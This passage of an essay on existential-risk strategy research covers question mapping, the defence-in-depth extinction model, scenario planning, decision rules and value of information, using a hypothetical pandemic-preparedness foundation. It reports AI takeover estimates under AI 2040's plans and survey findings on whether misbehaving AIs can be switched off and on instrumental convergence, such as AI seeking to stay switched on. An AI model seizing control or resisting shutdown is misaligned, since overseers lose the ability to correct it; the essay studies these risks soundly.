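The most ambitious attempt at such a map was Michael Aird's *Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020), written for Convergence Analysis. Longtermists give great weight to how their actions affect the long-term future. Aird collected questions whose answers might be crucial considerations for them, divided each into the smaller questions it depends on, and linked them to relevant reading. He was mostly interested in questions where different beliefs explain why people favour different strategies, or where some people think learning more would change their plans. He also wanted questions that some longtermists seemed never to have noticed. He left out points that nearly all longtermists agree on and mostly set ethics aside.

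One branch starts with how valuable work on biological risks is and how best to approach it. Below that is the question of how much priority longtermists should give these risks, which depends partly on how much existential risk pandemics involving synthetic biology pose. At the bottom are three more specific questions: whether to worry more about accidental or deliberate creation of a dangerous pathogen, whether to worry more about accidental or deliberate release, and which kinds of actors are the most worrying.

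The answers could change what the foundation does. A campaign for tighter oversight directly addresses the main danger if that is an accident in a legitimate laboratory, but does much less if it is a group working in secret, because the group will ignore the rules. A stockpile of protective equipment could help in both cases if the equipment works against the pathogen. So the staff could agree on how large the total risk is and still prefer different options because they disagree about its source.

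Whoever makes such a map has to decide where each branch ends. The nuclear branch of Aird's map stops at whether attackers would target the enemy's weapons or its cities, and doesn't cover which cities they would choose. Aird acknowledged that these limits are partly arbitrary.

The map contains no answers and does not show how much an answer to one question should change anyone's view of another. Aird hoped that others would add formal models into which readers could put their own estimates, and perhaps a systematic survey of what people in the field believe. Max Daniel, who had run internal surveys on similar questions at the Future of Humanity Institute and another research group, replied that he would not feel comfortable letting the results directly influence an organisation's goals. He had found it very hard to decide exactly what to ask, for example about different types of AI risk,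 and people interpreted the same question differently. He suspected that many respondents had no stable view and essentially made up a number. He later allowed that asking a carefully selected group a few carefully selected questions could be useful. Anyone who attaches probabilities to a map like Aird's will probably face the same problems.

### What outsiders miss

A reader of Flynn's post raised a more basic doubt about this kind of work. AI strategy depends on governments, academic communities and companies, and people may understand such organisations better through long experience than through theory. The reader, who had experience of the medical establishment, predicted that if ten clever outsiders tried to divide up the possibilities for it in the way Leung suggested, they would "hallucinate some nonsense" that an insider could refute within minutes. It might therefore be better to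 look for people with senior experience in the relevant institutions than for people who are good at disentangling. Since such people are hard to find, the reader suggested that others could meanwhile work in or with these institutions on less important issues.

This is a thought experiment, but something similar happened to Aird's map. His section on recovery from a global catastrophe included the question of how many survivors humanity would need for enough genetic diversity. Mike McLaren, a commenter with a background in population biology, wrote that genetics was probably not the most important factor. He argued that 10,000 survivors in about 100 scattered groups would be more likely to die out from a harsh environment, bad luck, lost knowledge or a lack of tools than from inbreeding. He added that the usual calculations are based on a population that has long been stable, but these survivors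 would still carry much of the variation of the huge population they came from. A little migration between the groups could spread that variation among them.

Aird had already suspected that genetic diversity was not among the most important factors, and he had listed a separate question about how many people an advanced economy needs. But he conceded that he had left out other factors known to conservation biologists, such as habitat fragmentation, because he hadn't thought of them. The objection is therefore right about how such gaps arise. However, McLaren found this gap because Aird had published his questions. McLaren improved the map without suggesting that making it was a mistake.

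The objection is strongest where an option depends on how a particular institution behaves. The foundation's staff can't work out from first principles how a health ministry would respond to a campaign. Rozendal and colleagues accept that people who engage with policymakers learn things they couldn't learn from outside, though they warn that a clumsy approach can do damage. Asking a few former officials to criticise the short list would be a cheap and fairly safe compromise. But insiders have a much smaller advantage on questions that no institution has faced. Nobody has experience of an engineered pandemic that threatens civilisation, and a career in medicine doesn't prepare anyone to weigh that danger against nuclear war.

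Allan Dafoe's advice bears on what people should do once they have a map. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Robert Wiblin asked him which question in AI governance was the most important to deal with quickly. Dafoe agreed that some problems matter more than others, but he thought the field was too unsure which core problems were precise and self-contained enough to concentrate on. He recommended that newcomers get a feel for the research landscape, then consider their background, their interests and any neglected idea they might have. He thought the field should try to match people to problems instead of sending everyone to the same one. A historian, for example, could study the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, as a precedent for AI.

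Dafoe still called disentanglement the highest priority for research, but he considered it hard to do at scale and thought researchers had by then identified enough tractable questions for people from many disciplines to start on. His *AI Governance* is itself a map of the field, a research agenda that lists the questions that could be pivotal. So his advice does not weaken the case for mapping the questions, but it does count against ranking all of them before anyone begins to work on them.

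It is also advice for individuals, and it could mislead a funder who followed it too closely. In the same interview, Dafoe said that researchers should choose their methods to suit the question, and look for the keys where they dropped them instead of under the lamp. That conflicts slightly with choosing a question to suit one's background. If most of the foundation's applicants are vaccine scientists, matching people to problems will fill its programme with vaccine projects, and nobody will be studying who might release a pathogen on purpose. The staff can see that gap on a map like Aird's, but to fill it they would have to seek out someone who has studied terrorism or secret weapons programmes.

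## Building, modelling and comparing strategies

The foundation's staff have listed five options against engineered pandemics, with notes on how each might go wrong. The list treats each option as if it would happen alone, but the foundation will probably pay for several, other funders will pay for more, and each will affect how well the rest work. Convergence Analysis therefore advises researchers not to put too much effort into modelling single options before combining them.

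### Packages and sequences

Convergence Analysis gives the example of a biosecurity strategy that combines funding doctorates, recruiting senior researchers, and connecting experts with policymakers. Each part is fairly weak alone. Doctoral students need supervisors who know the subject, and a young field has few of them. Senior researchers need junior colleagues to get much done. Introductions to policymakers achieve little if the experts have nothing to recommend. Someone who assessed the three parts separately might reject them all, even though together they could build a working field.

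The order of the stages matters too, though Convergence Analysis does not say which is best. A doctorate takes several years, and students who start before any senior researchers arrive will have nobody to supervise them, so it seems sensible to recruit senior researchers first. Introductions to policymakers could then grow with the number of experts. But officials know which questions they need answered, and a few early meetings could influence what the students choose to study, so the stages should probably overlap.

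One option can also undermine another. Two items on the foundation's list, the public campaign for tighter oversight and the grants conditional on safety rules, both aim to make laboratories safer. But the grants need scientists' cooperation, and the campaign may make scientists less willing to cooperate. It is also easier to start with the grants and move to a campaign than to do the reverse. If talks about the grant rules fail, the foundation can still start a campaign, but scientists who have spent a year defending themselves in the newspapers are unlikely to help draft rules.

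Five options can be combined into 31 packages, or 325 if their order matters. Nobody can model that many, so the staff will have to use judgement to discard most of them.

Not everyone thinks this much planning is necessary. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* describes four kinds of helpful work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI projects, and information security. It concludes that working on these is about as much of a plan as people need for now. That is reasonable if all four help and hardly affect one another. But the playbook acknowledges that many of its readers assume the careful AI projects do more harm than good. Whether they are right may depend on another of the four, standards, since a careful company does more good if its rivals are bound by them.

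Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* goes further by combining goals for an imaginary AI developer called Magma, and strategies for reaching them, with rules of thumb for dividing Magma's limited resources between the goals over time. Redwood intends it as a rough playbook that Magma would adapt as new information came in. The foundation could plan similarly by deciding now what it will fund first and what would make it change its plan.

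### Three chances to stop a catastrophe

Once the staff have a few candidate strategies, they need to work out how each would affect the risk. They could do this in words or with a diagram, starting from what similar strategies have done in the past. They could also build a quantitative model. Convergence Analysis mentions ALLFED's model of a package of measures for producing alternative foods. ALLFED is an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

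A simple model of extinction risk comes from Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They divide humanity's defences into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. A danger has to get past all three. Let *c* be the probability that it gets past prevention in a given period, *g* the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction is

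$$p=c\times g\times e$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three probabilities is 0.1, so the risk is 0.001. If the foundation halves one of them, the risk falls by 0.0005. If it halves two, the risk falls by 0.00075. Adding two separate reductions of 0.0005 would give 0.001, wrongly implying that the foundation had eliminated the risk. The error grows with more organisations. If three of them each halved a different probability, and each claimed the 0.0005 reduction it would have achieved by acting alone, their claims would total 0.0015, one and a half times the original risk.

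The staff should therefore compare proportional changes, because halving any of the three probabilities halves *p*, however large or small that probability was. So Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest asking which layer's probability one can halve the most times. That is usually hard for a probability close to 1. For example, a large asteroid impact would cause global damage almost at once, so trying to contain it would achieve little. Money would be better spent on detecting and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food supplies.

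When all three layers have a decent chance of working, they recommend spending on each of them, because the cheapest improvements in any layer run out. Suppose the first million spent on a layer halves the chance that it fails, but a second million cuts the remaining chance by only a quarter. Spending two million on one layer would bring the risk down to 37.5% of its original level, while spending a million on each of two layers would bring it down to 25%. A small funder, however, may run out of money before it exhausts the best opportunities in one layer, and should then spend only on that layer.

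The foundation's options fall into different layers. Tighter oversight is prevention. A vaccine platform and cleaner air are mainly response, and they do much more good if they start working early, because an outbreak whose cases double every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month. The enlarged stockpile is partly response and partly resilience, because it would still be useful if the response failed.

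The formula is correct, since *g* and *e* are defined as probabilities given that the earlier layers have failed. But it can give the wrong answer when someone changes one of the numbers and assumes that the others stay the same. Suppose half of all catastrophes would begin with accidents and half with deliberate attacks, and that accidents are much easier to contain, so *g* is 0.02 for accidents and 0.18 for attacks, an average of 0.1. Eliminating every accident would halve *c*, but all the remaining catastrophes would be attacks, so *g* would rise to 0.18. The total risk would fall only from 0.001 to 0.0009, a cut of 10% rather than the 50% the foundation would calculate if it kept *g* at 0.1.

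Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left out interactions between layers. They mention that restricting traffic during a pandemic might strengthen response but weaken resilience by slowing research on a treatment. Other events can weaken several layers at once. A regional war that nobody expects to cause extinction could still damage the international cooperation that many defences rely on.

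The model also covers only extinction. A funder who cares about the people a catastrophe short of extinction would kill has an extra reason to favour prevention, because the other two layers act only after the damage has begun.

### Testing strategies in several futures

A model like this needs probabilities, and for some dangers nobody can supply good ones. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis argues that AI is such a case. AI experts disagree widely about when important developments will come, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, but the arrival of advanced AI has no precedent. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. The Forecasting Research Institute later had experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction,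 debate existential risks for months, but the two groups' views on AI did not converge.

Katzke recommends *scenario planning* as a complement to forecasting. Planners test each strategy in several plausible futures, or scenarios, instead of relying on one predicted future. To build the scenarios, they choose *strategic parameters*, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which strategies make sense, and give each parameter a few possible values. Each combination of values is a scenario.

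One of his examples combines two parameters. The first is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, will arrive in about five years, in about 20, or not in the foreseeable future. The second is whether making AI safe turns out to be easy, moderately hard or extremely hard. Together they give nine scenarios. The parameters are worth considering together because the best outcome on one may depend on the other. Someone might generally prefer AGI to come later, but prefer it sooner if safety turned out to be easy, since people would then get the benefits earlier.

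The foundation's staff have already noticed two uncertainties that affect their choice: where a dangerous pathogen would come from and whether protective equipment would block it. Treating each as a parameter with two possible values gives four scenarios.

| | Equipment blocks the pathogen | Equipment does not block it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident in a legitimate laboratory | Both the campaign and the stockpile help | Only the campaign helps |
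| Attack by a secret group | Only the stockpile helps | Neither helps much |

The staff can learn from this table without knowing how likely any scenario is. The campaign and the stockpile cover each other's gaps, which is a reason to consider combining them. The bottom right corner needs a different kind of option, perhaps a vaccine platform or intelligence work against secret weapons programmes.

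The method quickly becomes unwieldy as parameters are added. Katzke puts the limit for working through scenarios by hand at around four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield, in a study of European competition law and AI, chose parameters that allowed 486 combinations, so they mostly considered each parameter separately and missed the effects of combining them. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations, so they surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that best represented clusters of the answers. But this relies on expert forecasts again, and doubts about those forecasts were the reason for using scenarios.

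In a third approach, Clarke and colleagues drew a diagram of how 26 parameters influence one another and the chance of catastrophe. A planner can represent a strategy as a change to one part of the diagram. Katzke considers this approach fragile because every link has to be right and the links describe a process nobody has seen.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began its own exercise with 25 parameters, which would have allowed more than 33 million scenarios even with only two values each. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reduced these to five futures for policymakers to test their plans against, including one in which AI capabilities largely stop improving. Whoever chooses the scenarios has a lot of influence over the result, since a strategy can look robust simply because the scenario in which it would fail was left out.

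Scenario planners also need a standard for success. Katzke distinguishes *threat models*, which describe how a catastrophe could happen, from *theories of victory*, which describe how people could avoid one. He thinks theories of victory may be more useful, because planning for a particular result is more straightforward than planning against many bad ones. He also wants a victory to last. A constant 1% risk of catastrophe per year adds up to about 63% over a century. If the annual risk instead halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 18%. So a plan that holds the risk at a constant low level may only delay a catastrophe.

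The same approach works outside AI. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which places would best withstand a global catastrophe, considers seven kinds of disaster, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and pandemics. No place is resilient against all of them. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, but it would still need continued trade and cooperation. The review also finds that many of the features that make a place resilient conflict with one another, so planners who optimise for one disaster may weaken a country against another.

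### Estimates for the largest questions

Usually no single strategy is best in every scenario, so the choice depends on how likely each scenario is. *Worldview investigations* are long reports meant to help estimate these likelihoods. Each addresses a basic question, such as when AI systems will be able to transform the economy or how hard it will be to align them, and gives a tentative best guess, preferably as a probability.

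Investigators typically break the question down. To estimate the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, for example, they could first ask whether it will become possible and affordable by then to build systems that make and carry out plans and outperform the best people at powerful activities like science and strategy. They could then ask whether people would have strong reasons to build such systems, whether the systems would seek power in ways nobody intended, and so on. They would multiply the conditional probabilities to get the answer, as in the three-layer model.

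The usual advice to investigators is to address the large question directly and reach a number, even though they cannot fully justify it and will have to revise it. It also includes showing drafts to critics early and explaining how confident they are in each claim and why. A number makes disagreements easier to locate. If one person puts the risk at 5% and another at 50%, they can compare their estimates for each step of the argument to see where they disagree. Small differences at each step can also produce a large difference in the result. With six steps, assigning each a probability of 80% gives 26% overall, while assigning each 90% gives 53%.

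A good report of this kind may take one to five years of full-time work. Supporters think the effort is necessary because papers of under a hundred pages can rarely be thorough enough to change anyone's mind about a large question. Critics answer that science normally advances through short papers that others can check, and that the overall picture emerges from them. Both sides can cite Saif Khan's research on the semiconductor supply chain, because he published a series of shorter papers and then combined them into a larger synthesis himself. Supporters believe this almost never works when different authors try to build on each other's short papers, because much of what a researcher learns is never written down.

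An investigation may change how much weight the staff give to each scenario, but it cannot replace the scenarios. If the most likely one has a 30% chance, the staff still need to know how their plan would do in the other 70% of cases.

### Plans that depend on political will

A strategist may also not know how much the relevant people are willing to do. The best policy is of little use if no government will adopt it, and a modest policy wastes an opportunity if governments would have accepted more. One answer is to prepare plans for different levels of political will.

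AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) does this for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at everything. It describes, year by year, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to hold superintelligence back until 2040, instead of letting it arrive soon after 2030. The team calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *AI 2040* also describes what the United States might do if it cannot or will not make such a deal. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the estimates published with the plans. The two outcome columns below show the median estimates of one team member, Eli Lifland, assuming the United States attempts the given plan from early 2029. A "takeover" means that AI systems with goals nobody intended seize control. The last column gives the range of odds from five team members.

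| Plan | What happens in the United States | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The government agrees a verified slowdown with China and makes AI research transparent | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The government sabotages Chinese AI projects and uses the longer lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The government slows its own companies by regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
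| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plan A, which Lifland rates highest, is among the least likely to happen, but it may still be worth working for. Suppose an advocate can push either for Plan A or for domestic regulation (C+), and that the country ends up with Plan D if the advocate fails. Compared with Plan D, Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points, and C+ would raise it by 20. So the advocate should push for Plan A unless the same effort would add at least 2.35 times as much to the chance of C+ being adopted. That could easily be the case for someone with good contacts among domestic regulators and none in foreign policy.

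The plans can also be pursued in sequence. According to Hamamoto, the team suggested in August 2026 that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and then try to extend it internationally. The team argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have fewer advanced American models and methods to copy. An advocate who accepts this doesn't have to choose between C+ and A at the start.

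Under another option, Plan S, countries would halt frontier AI development for at least several years. The team has some sympathy for Plan S and thinks it might be better than Plan A, but expects a complete halt to collapse within a decade or so and the race to resume. Hamamoto reports that they think the choice between the two plans depends on how long a deal with China would last and how hard alignment is, which are both strategic parameters in Katzke's sense. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, thinks alignment by anything like current methods is so hard that only a halt has a real chance.

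Writing a plan as a story is a good way to find missing steps. In an interview with Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, said that many ambitious plans fail when people work out in detail how they would go. He calls this test "scenario scrutiny". For instance, someone who writes "the two countries verify the deal" must then explain how inspectors would find chips that smugglers sold without keeping records. But a story follows only one path, and its writers choose when the plan has good or bad luck. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, objected that readers could not easily tell which parts of Plan A were aims and which were there for realism.

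All the plans in the table also assume that AI could automate AI research by about 2030. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin. The blogger thezvi, who quotes Lee in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepts the premise but agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. The comparison therefore holds fixed the assumption that many critics dispute. A government could test Plan A in the scenario from Özcan and colleagues in which progress stalls. In that scenario, it would fund inspections and impose restrictions for little benefit.

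The team members' estimates differ a great deal. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D, while Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gives 55%. For Plan A, the individual estimates range from 70% to 81%. If these figures are comparable, moving from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimates and by at most 26 on Greenblatt's. They agree that Plan A is better, but could reasonably disagree about how much to sacrifice for it.

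Some planners try to do without such estimates. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* praises a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that lists what would have to go right in each of four possible futures for AI governance. Barnett and Scher prefer "Off Switch and Halt", which seems to need the fewest conditions and has several ways to succeed. Counting conditions is a useful check on wishful thinking, but some conditions are harder to meet than others. A plan that needs five independent conditions, each 90% likely, will work 59% of the time, while one that needs only two, each 20% likely, will work 4% of the time.

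### Choosing between the campaign and the stockpile

Suppose the oversight campaign and the stockpile cost the same, and the foundation can afford only one. The numbers here are invented, and the units of risk are arbitrary. The campaign has a 60% chance of succeeding and cutting the risk by 10 units. It has a 40% chance of backfiring politically, perhaps because scientists and governments turn against the whole subject, and adding 8 units. The stockpile is certain to cut the risk by 3 units.

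The most common rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. The staff multiply each result by its probability and add:

$$\text{campaign: } 0.6\times 10+0.4\times(-8)=2.8\qquad\text{stockpile: } 3$$

So the stockpile wins, narrowly.

A more cautious rule, often called *maximin*, is to choose the option with the best worst case. The campaign's worst result is 8 units of added risk, while the stockpile's is a 3-unit reduction, so the stockpile is again the better choice.

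Under a third rule, *minimax regret*, the staff choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the most it could fall short of the best available choice. If politics favours the campaign, choosing the stockpile gives up 10 − 3 = 7 units. If the campaign backfires, choosing it leaves the staff 3 − (−8) = 11 units worse off than the stockpile would have. The stockpile has the smaller maximum regret, so the staff choose it.

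| | Campaign succeeds (0.6) | Campaign backfires (0.4) | Expected value | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the campaign | 10 | −8 | 2.8 | −8 | 11 |
| Fund the stockpile | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The agreement among the three rules is less reassuring than it looks. The expected values are almost equal, and the campaign's is higher if its chance of success exceeds 11/18, or about 61%. Hardly anyone could tell a political campaign with a 60% chance of success from one with a 62% chance. The other two rules don't use probabilities. That is useful when nobody has any idea what the probabilities are, but it means the staff would still choose the stockpile if the campaign had a 99% chance of success, which seems absurd.

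Under minimax regret, adding an option can also change the ranking of the existing ones. Suppose the list gains a far more aggressive campaign, which would cut the risk by 16 units if politics went well and raise it by 20 if it backfired. The stockpile's greatest regret rises to 16 − 3 = 13 units, while the original campaign's stays at 11 and the aggressive campaign's is 23. The staff would now choose the original campaign over the stockpile because of a third option they don't intend to fund. This matters for strategy research because, as the mapping stage showed, nobody can be sure that the list of options is complete.

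For most funders, expected value is probably still the best starting point, with the worst case as a check on options that could do serious and lasting damage. Convergence Analysis suggests that researchers can calculate expected value explicitly or use qualitative judgements that capture the same idea. It also expects the best strategies to be far better than typical ones, as with start-ups. If that is true, funders can often find a good option with fairly rough estimates, since a strategy ten times better than the rest will still rank first if the estimates are off by a factor of two.

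When people rank many options by uncertain estimates, the top option often ranks first partly because someone overestimated it. The staff should expect it to do less well than the model predicts, especially if its estimate rests on less evidence than the others.

The inputs for existential risk are often poor. *Extinction of the human species* finds reasonably robust data in the literature on natural threats, with an extremely low estimated chance of extinction, but far more uncertainty about the threats people create, which most strategies address. There is no record of past campaigns against engineered extinction, so a figure like 0.6 would have to come from judgement and loosely similar cases. Similarly, Hamamoto reports that Lifland is not at all confident in the exact percentages in his own table, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

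The campaign-and-stockpile model also leaves out interactions between the two options. A backlash against the campaign might make officials less willing to buy protective equipment, so other people's stockpiles would shrink. A large stockpile might make officials feel safe enough to ignore laboratory rules. Either effect could easily be larger than the 0.2-unit difference between the options.

So the staff would mislead their trustees by reporting that the stockpile is 0.2 units better. Reporting the threshold would be more honest. The trustees may never agree on whether the campaign has a 55% or a 65% chance of success, but they would know to focus their debate on that probability, and perhaps to pay someone to study it.

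## What it is worth to reduce strategic uncertainty

The trustees could pay for a study of whether the oversight campaign would succeed. The study would be worth the money only if they are really unsure and the answer could change what they fund. The case for more strategy research on existential risk depends on the same two conditions.

### Signs that the field is uncertain

Rozendal and colleagues list six things that people with strategic clarity would know: who the actors are, what actions are available, what the likely results are, which sequences of actions make good plans, how to rank those plans, and that they have missed no important consideration. The four stages of strategy research can supply the first five, at least in part. Nobody can be sure of the sixth, because there is no visible sign of a crucial consideration that everyone has missed.

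The last years of the campaign against smallpox may have come close to this state. Health workers knew that vaccinating the people around each new case would stop the disease from spreading, and they could see from regular case counts whether it was working. People trying to prevent human extinction have no similar count to show whether their work is succeeding.

Rozendal and colleagues supported their claim that the field was far from strategic clarity mainly by noting that Flynn and Bostrom agreed. Better evidence comes from a funder that had money for AI governance and struggled to spend it.

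Luke Muehlhauser, who led this work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explained the difficulty in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). Tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase the risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics less of a zero-sum contest through economic growth, or leave too little time to prepare. In such cases of *sign uncertainty*, the funder doesn't know whether achieving a goal would be good or bad, even if it is sure the goal is achievable.

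Muehlhauser gave an example of how the risk of doing harm lowers a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. Now suppose the 60% consists of a 40% chance of achieving nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value falls to 20 units, or one per $50,000, even though success is still twice as likely as harm. A funder who backs long shots can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do harm.

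Open Philanthropy therefore declined to prioritise many goals that might have been good. It preferred to fund research into which goals were worth pursuing, work on the few goals it already trusted, and training for people who might be useful later. Muehlhauser had encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some other areas, such as grants for technical alignment work.

A year later he was blunter, naming the lack of strategic clarity as one of three reasons Open Philanthropy had been unable to spend money on AI governance as quickly as it wanted. (The others were a shortage of people who shared its concern for the long-term future, and the difficulty of designing research projects that others could carry out.) He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little agreement on which ones would do more good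 than harm, or even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, possibly because newcomers had brought more views.

This is one grantmaker's account, and it is about AI. Muehlhauser thought that clarity had been easier to reach in biosecurity, so the foundation choosing between pandemic measures may reach it more easily than a funder of AI governance would.

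One reader of the 2021 account was surprised that people had already tried hard to gain clarity, because he had seen hardly anyone take basic steps such as listing the plausible goals. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* contained such a list. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey, and the think tank Rethink Priorities sent it in October and November 2022 to 229 people it had reason to think knew the subject, of whom 107 replied. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential risk from AI accidents" but less specific than a single project. In global health, an example would be developing a cheaper malaria vaccine. Respondents said how they would feel about money going to each of 53 such goals. They also gave their theory of victory, their estimate of the risk and the date by which they expected AI to transform the world.

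Rethink Priorities shares the results separately, under a policy on how readers may pass them on. It later opened them to anyone with the link, partly because its view of the risks and benefits of sharing changed. The public description shows that a large funder was uncertain enough to pay for a survey of informed opinion, and that it had at least 53 goals to choose from. The description does not show how much the respondents disagreed.

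### Disagreement and what it means

More recent surveys do measure disagreement. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential risk work estimated the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100. The median answer was 25%, but the middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Some of this spread comes from the wording, since a few respondents did not count a loss of power if human values survived it. But critics pointed out that the organisers had mostly invited people with a similar outlook, so a broader group would probably have disagreed more.

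The same people also said whether the community should put more or less effort into various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). For the risk of AI systems seizing power, the average was −0.14, close to no change, because those who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more effort and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Knowing when it will arrive might therefore change what these people do. They agreed more about the risk that a small group of humans will use AI to seize power, to which 73% wanted to devote more effort.

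The gap is wider between specialists in AI safety and other AI researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for four of them were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
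|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. The exact gaps are unreliable, because only 10% of the people he contacted replied and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship.

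It is also unclear how much of this gap more research could close. About 63% of the respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. If unfamiliarity is the reason, explaining existing arguments better could reduce the disagreement without new research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their worry may have led to their familiarity.

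Experts can agree on practical measures while disagreeing about the larger picture. GovAI's 2023 *New Survey* asked experts about 50 safety and governance practices that the leading AI developers might adopt. A majority agreed with 49 of them, and average support was about 85%. Only about 16% disagreed with the most disputed practice, avoiding sudden jumps in capabilities. A company deciding whether to adopt one of these practices may not need much more strategy research, but a funder with money for only five still needs it to choose among them, because the list doesn't rank them by priority.

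Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has asked whether the field needs clarity, or instead consensus or coherence. By clarity he means a detailed account of the problem that leads to a definite plan. Consensus means that nearly everyone shares a plan, and coherence means only that different people's plans don't wreck one another. Maas thought several groups with clear but conflicting plans might serve the field as well as a single agreed plan, or better, provided the plans were coherent.

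If one funder favours the public campaign and another favours negotiating safety rules with scientists, they could agree to let the negotiations finish before the campaign begins, without settling who was right. Research on how plans interfere with each other could be useful even where research on which plan is best has stalled. But consensus alone guarantees very little, since everyone could agree on a harmful plan.

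### What the answer would be worth

The *value of information* is the difference between the result people can expect if they learn something before deciding and the result they can expect if they decide now. It depends on the decision as well as on what they learn.

In the foundation's example, the campaign has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 10 units and a 40% chance of adding 8, while the stockpile cuts it by 3 for certain. If the staff decide now, they choose the stockpile and get 3 units. If they could find out for certain whether the campaign would succeed, they would fund it when the answer was yes and buy the stockpile when it was no:

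$$0.6\times 10+0.4\times 3=7.2$$

So perfect knowledge is worth 4.2 units, which is more than the stockpile itself.

Real researchers make mistakes. Suppose the foundation hires one who gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. She will predict success in 56% of cases (48% correctly and 8% wrongly). When she does, the campaign's chance of success rises from 60% to 0.48/0.56, or about 86%, and its expected result is 7.43 units. When she predicts failure, the chance drops to about 27% and the expected result is −3.09, so the staff buy the stockpile. Overall, they can expect

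$$0.56\times 7.43+0.44\times 3=5.48$$

The study also costs money. If it takes a tenth of the budget, and results are proportional to the money left, the staff get 0.9 × 5.48 = 4.93 units. That is still well above the 3 units they would get without the study.

| How often the researcher is right | Expected result | After paying a tenth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 3.00 | (nothing to pay) |
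| 50%, but the staff follow her advice anyway | 2.90 | 2.61 |
| 55% | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| 80% | 5.48 | 4.93 |
| Always | 7.20 | 6.48 |

The study roughly breaks even if the researcher is right only 55% of the time. This threshold is low because the two options are almost equally good to begin with, so a little evidence is enough to change the choice, and because the staff have a lot to lose from a bad campaign. But the coin-toss row shows that following a researcher who is right 50% of the time would leave the staff worse off than doing no research. The staff may have no way to tell such a researcher from one who is right 80% of the time, since strategists seldom find out whether they were right.

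Research is also wasted if the people with the money ignore it. Let *a* be the chance that the trustees follow the researcher's advice instead of buying the stockpile regardless. The study pays if

$$0.9\times\big(5.48a+3(1-a)\big)>3$$

which holds when *a* is above about 13%. If funders act on such findings less often than that, the foundation should skip the study.

This threshold would be lower if other funders used the same study. If ten foundations of equal size faced the same choice, the study would cost 1% of their combined budget, and each would need only a 1.2% chance of acting on the result. However, this assumes that ten campaigns would do ten times as much good as one, which is doubtful.

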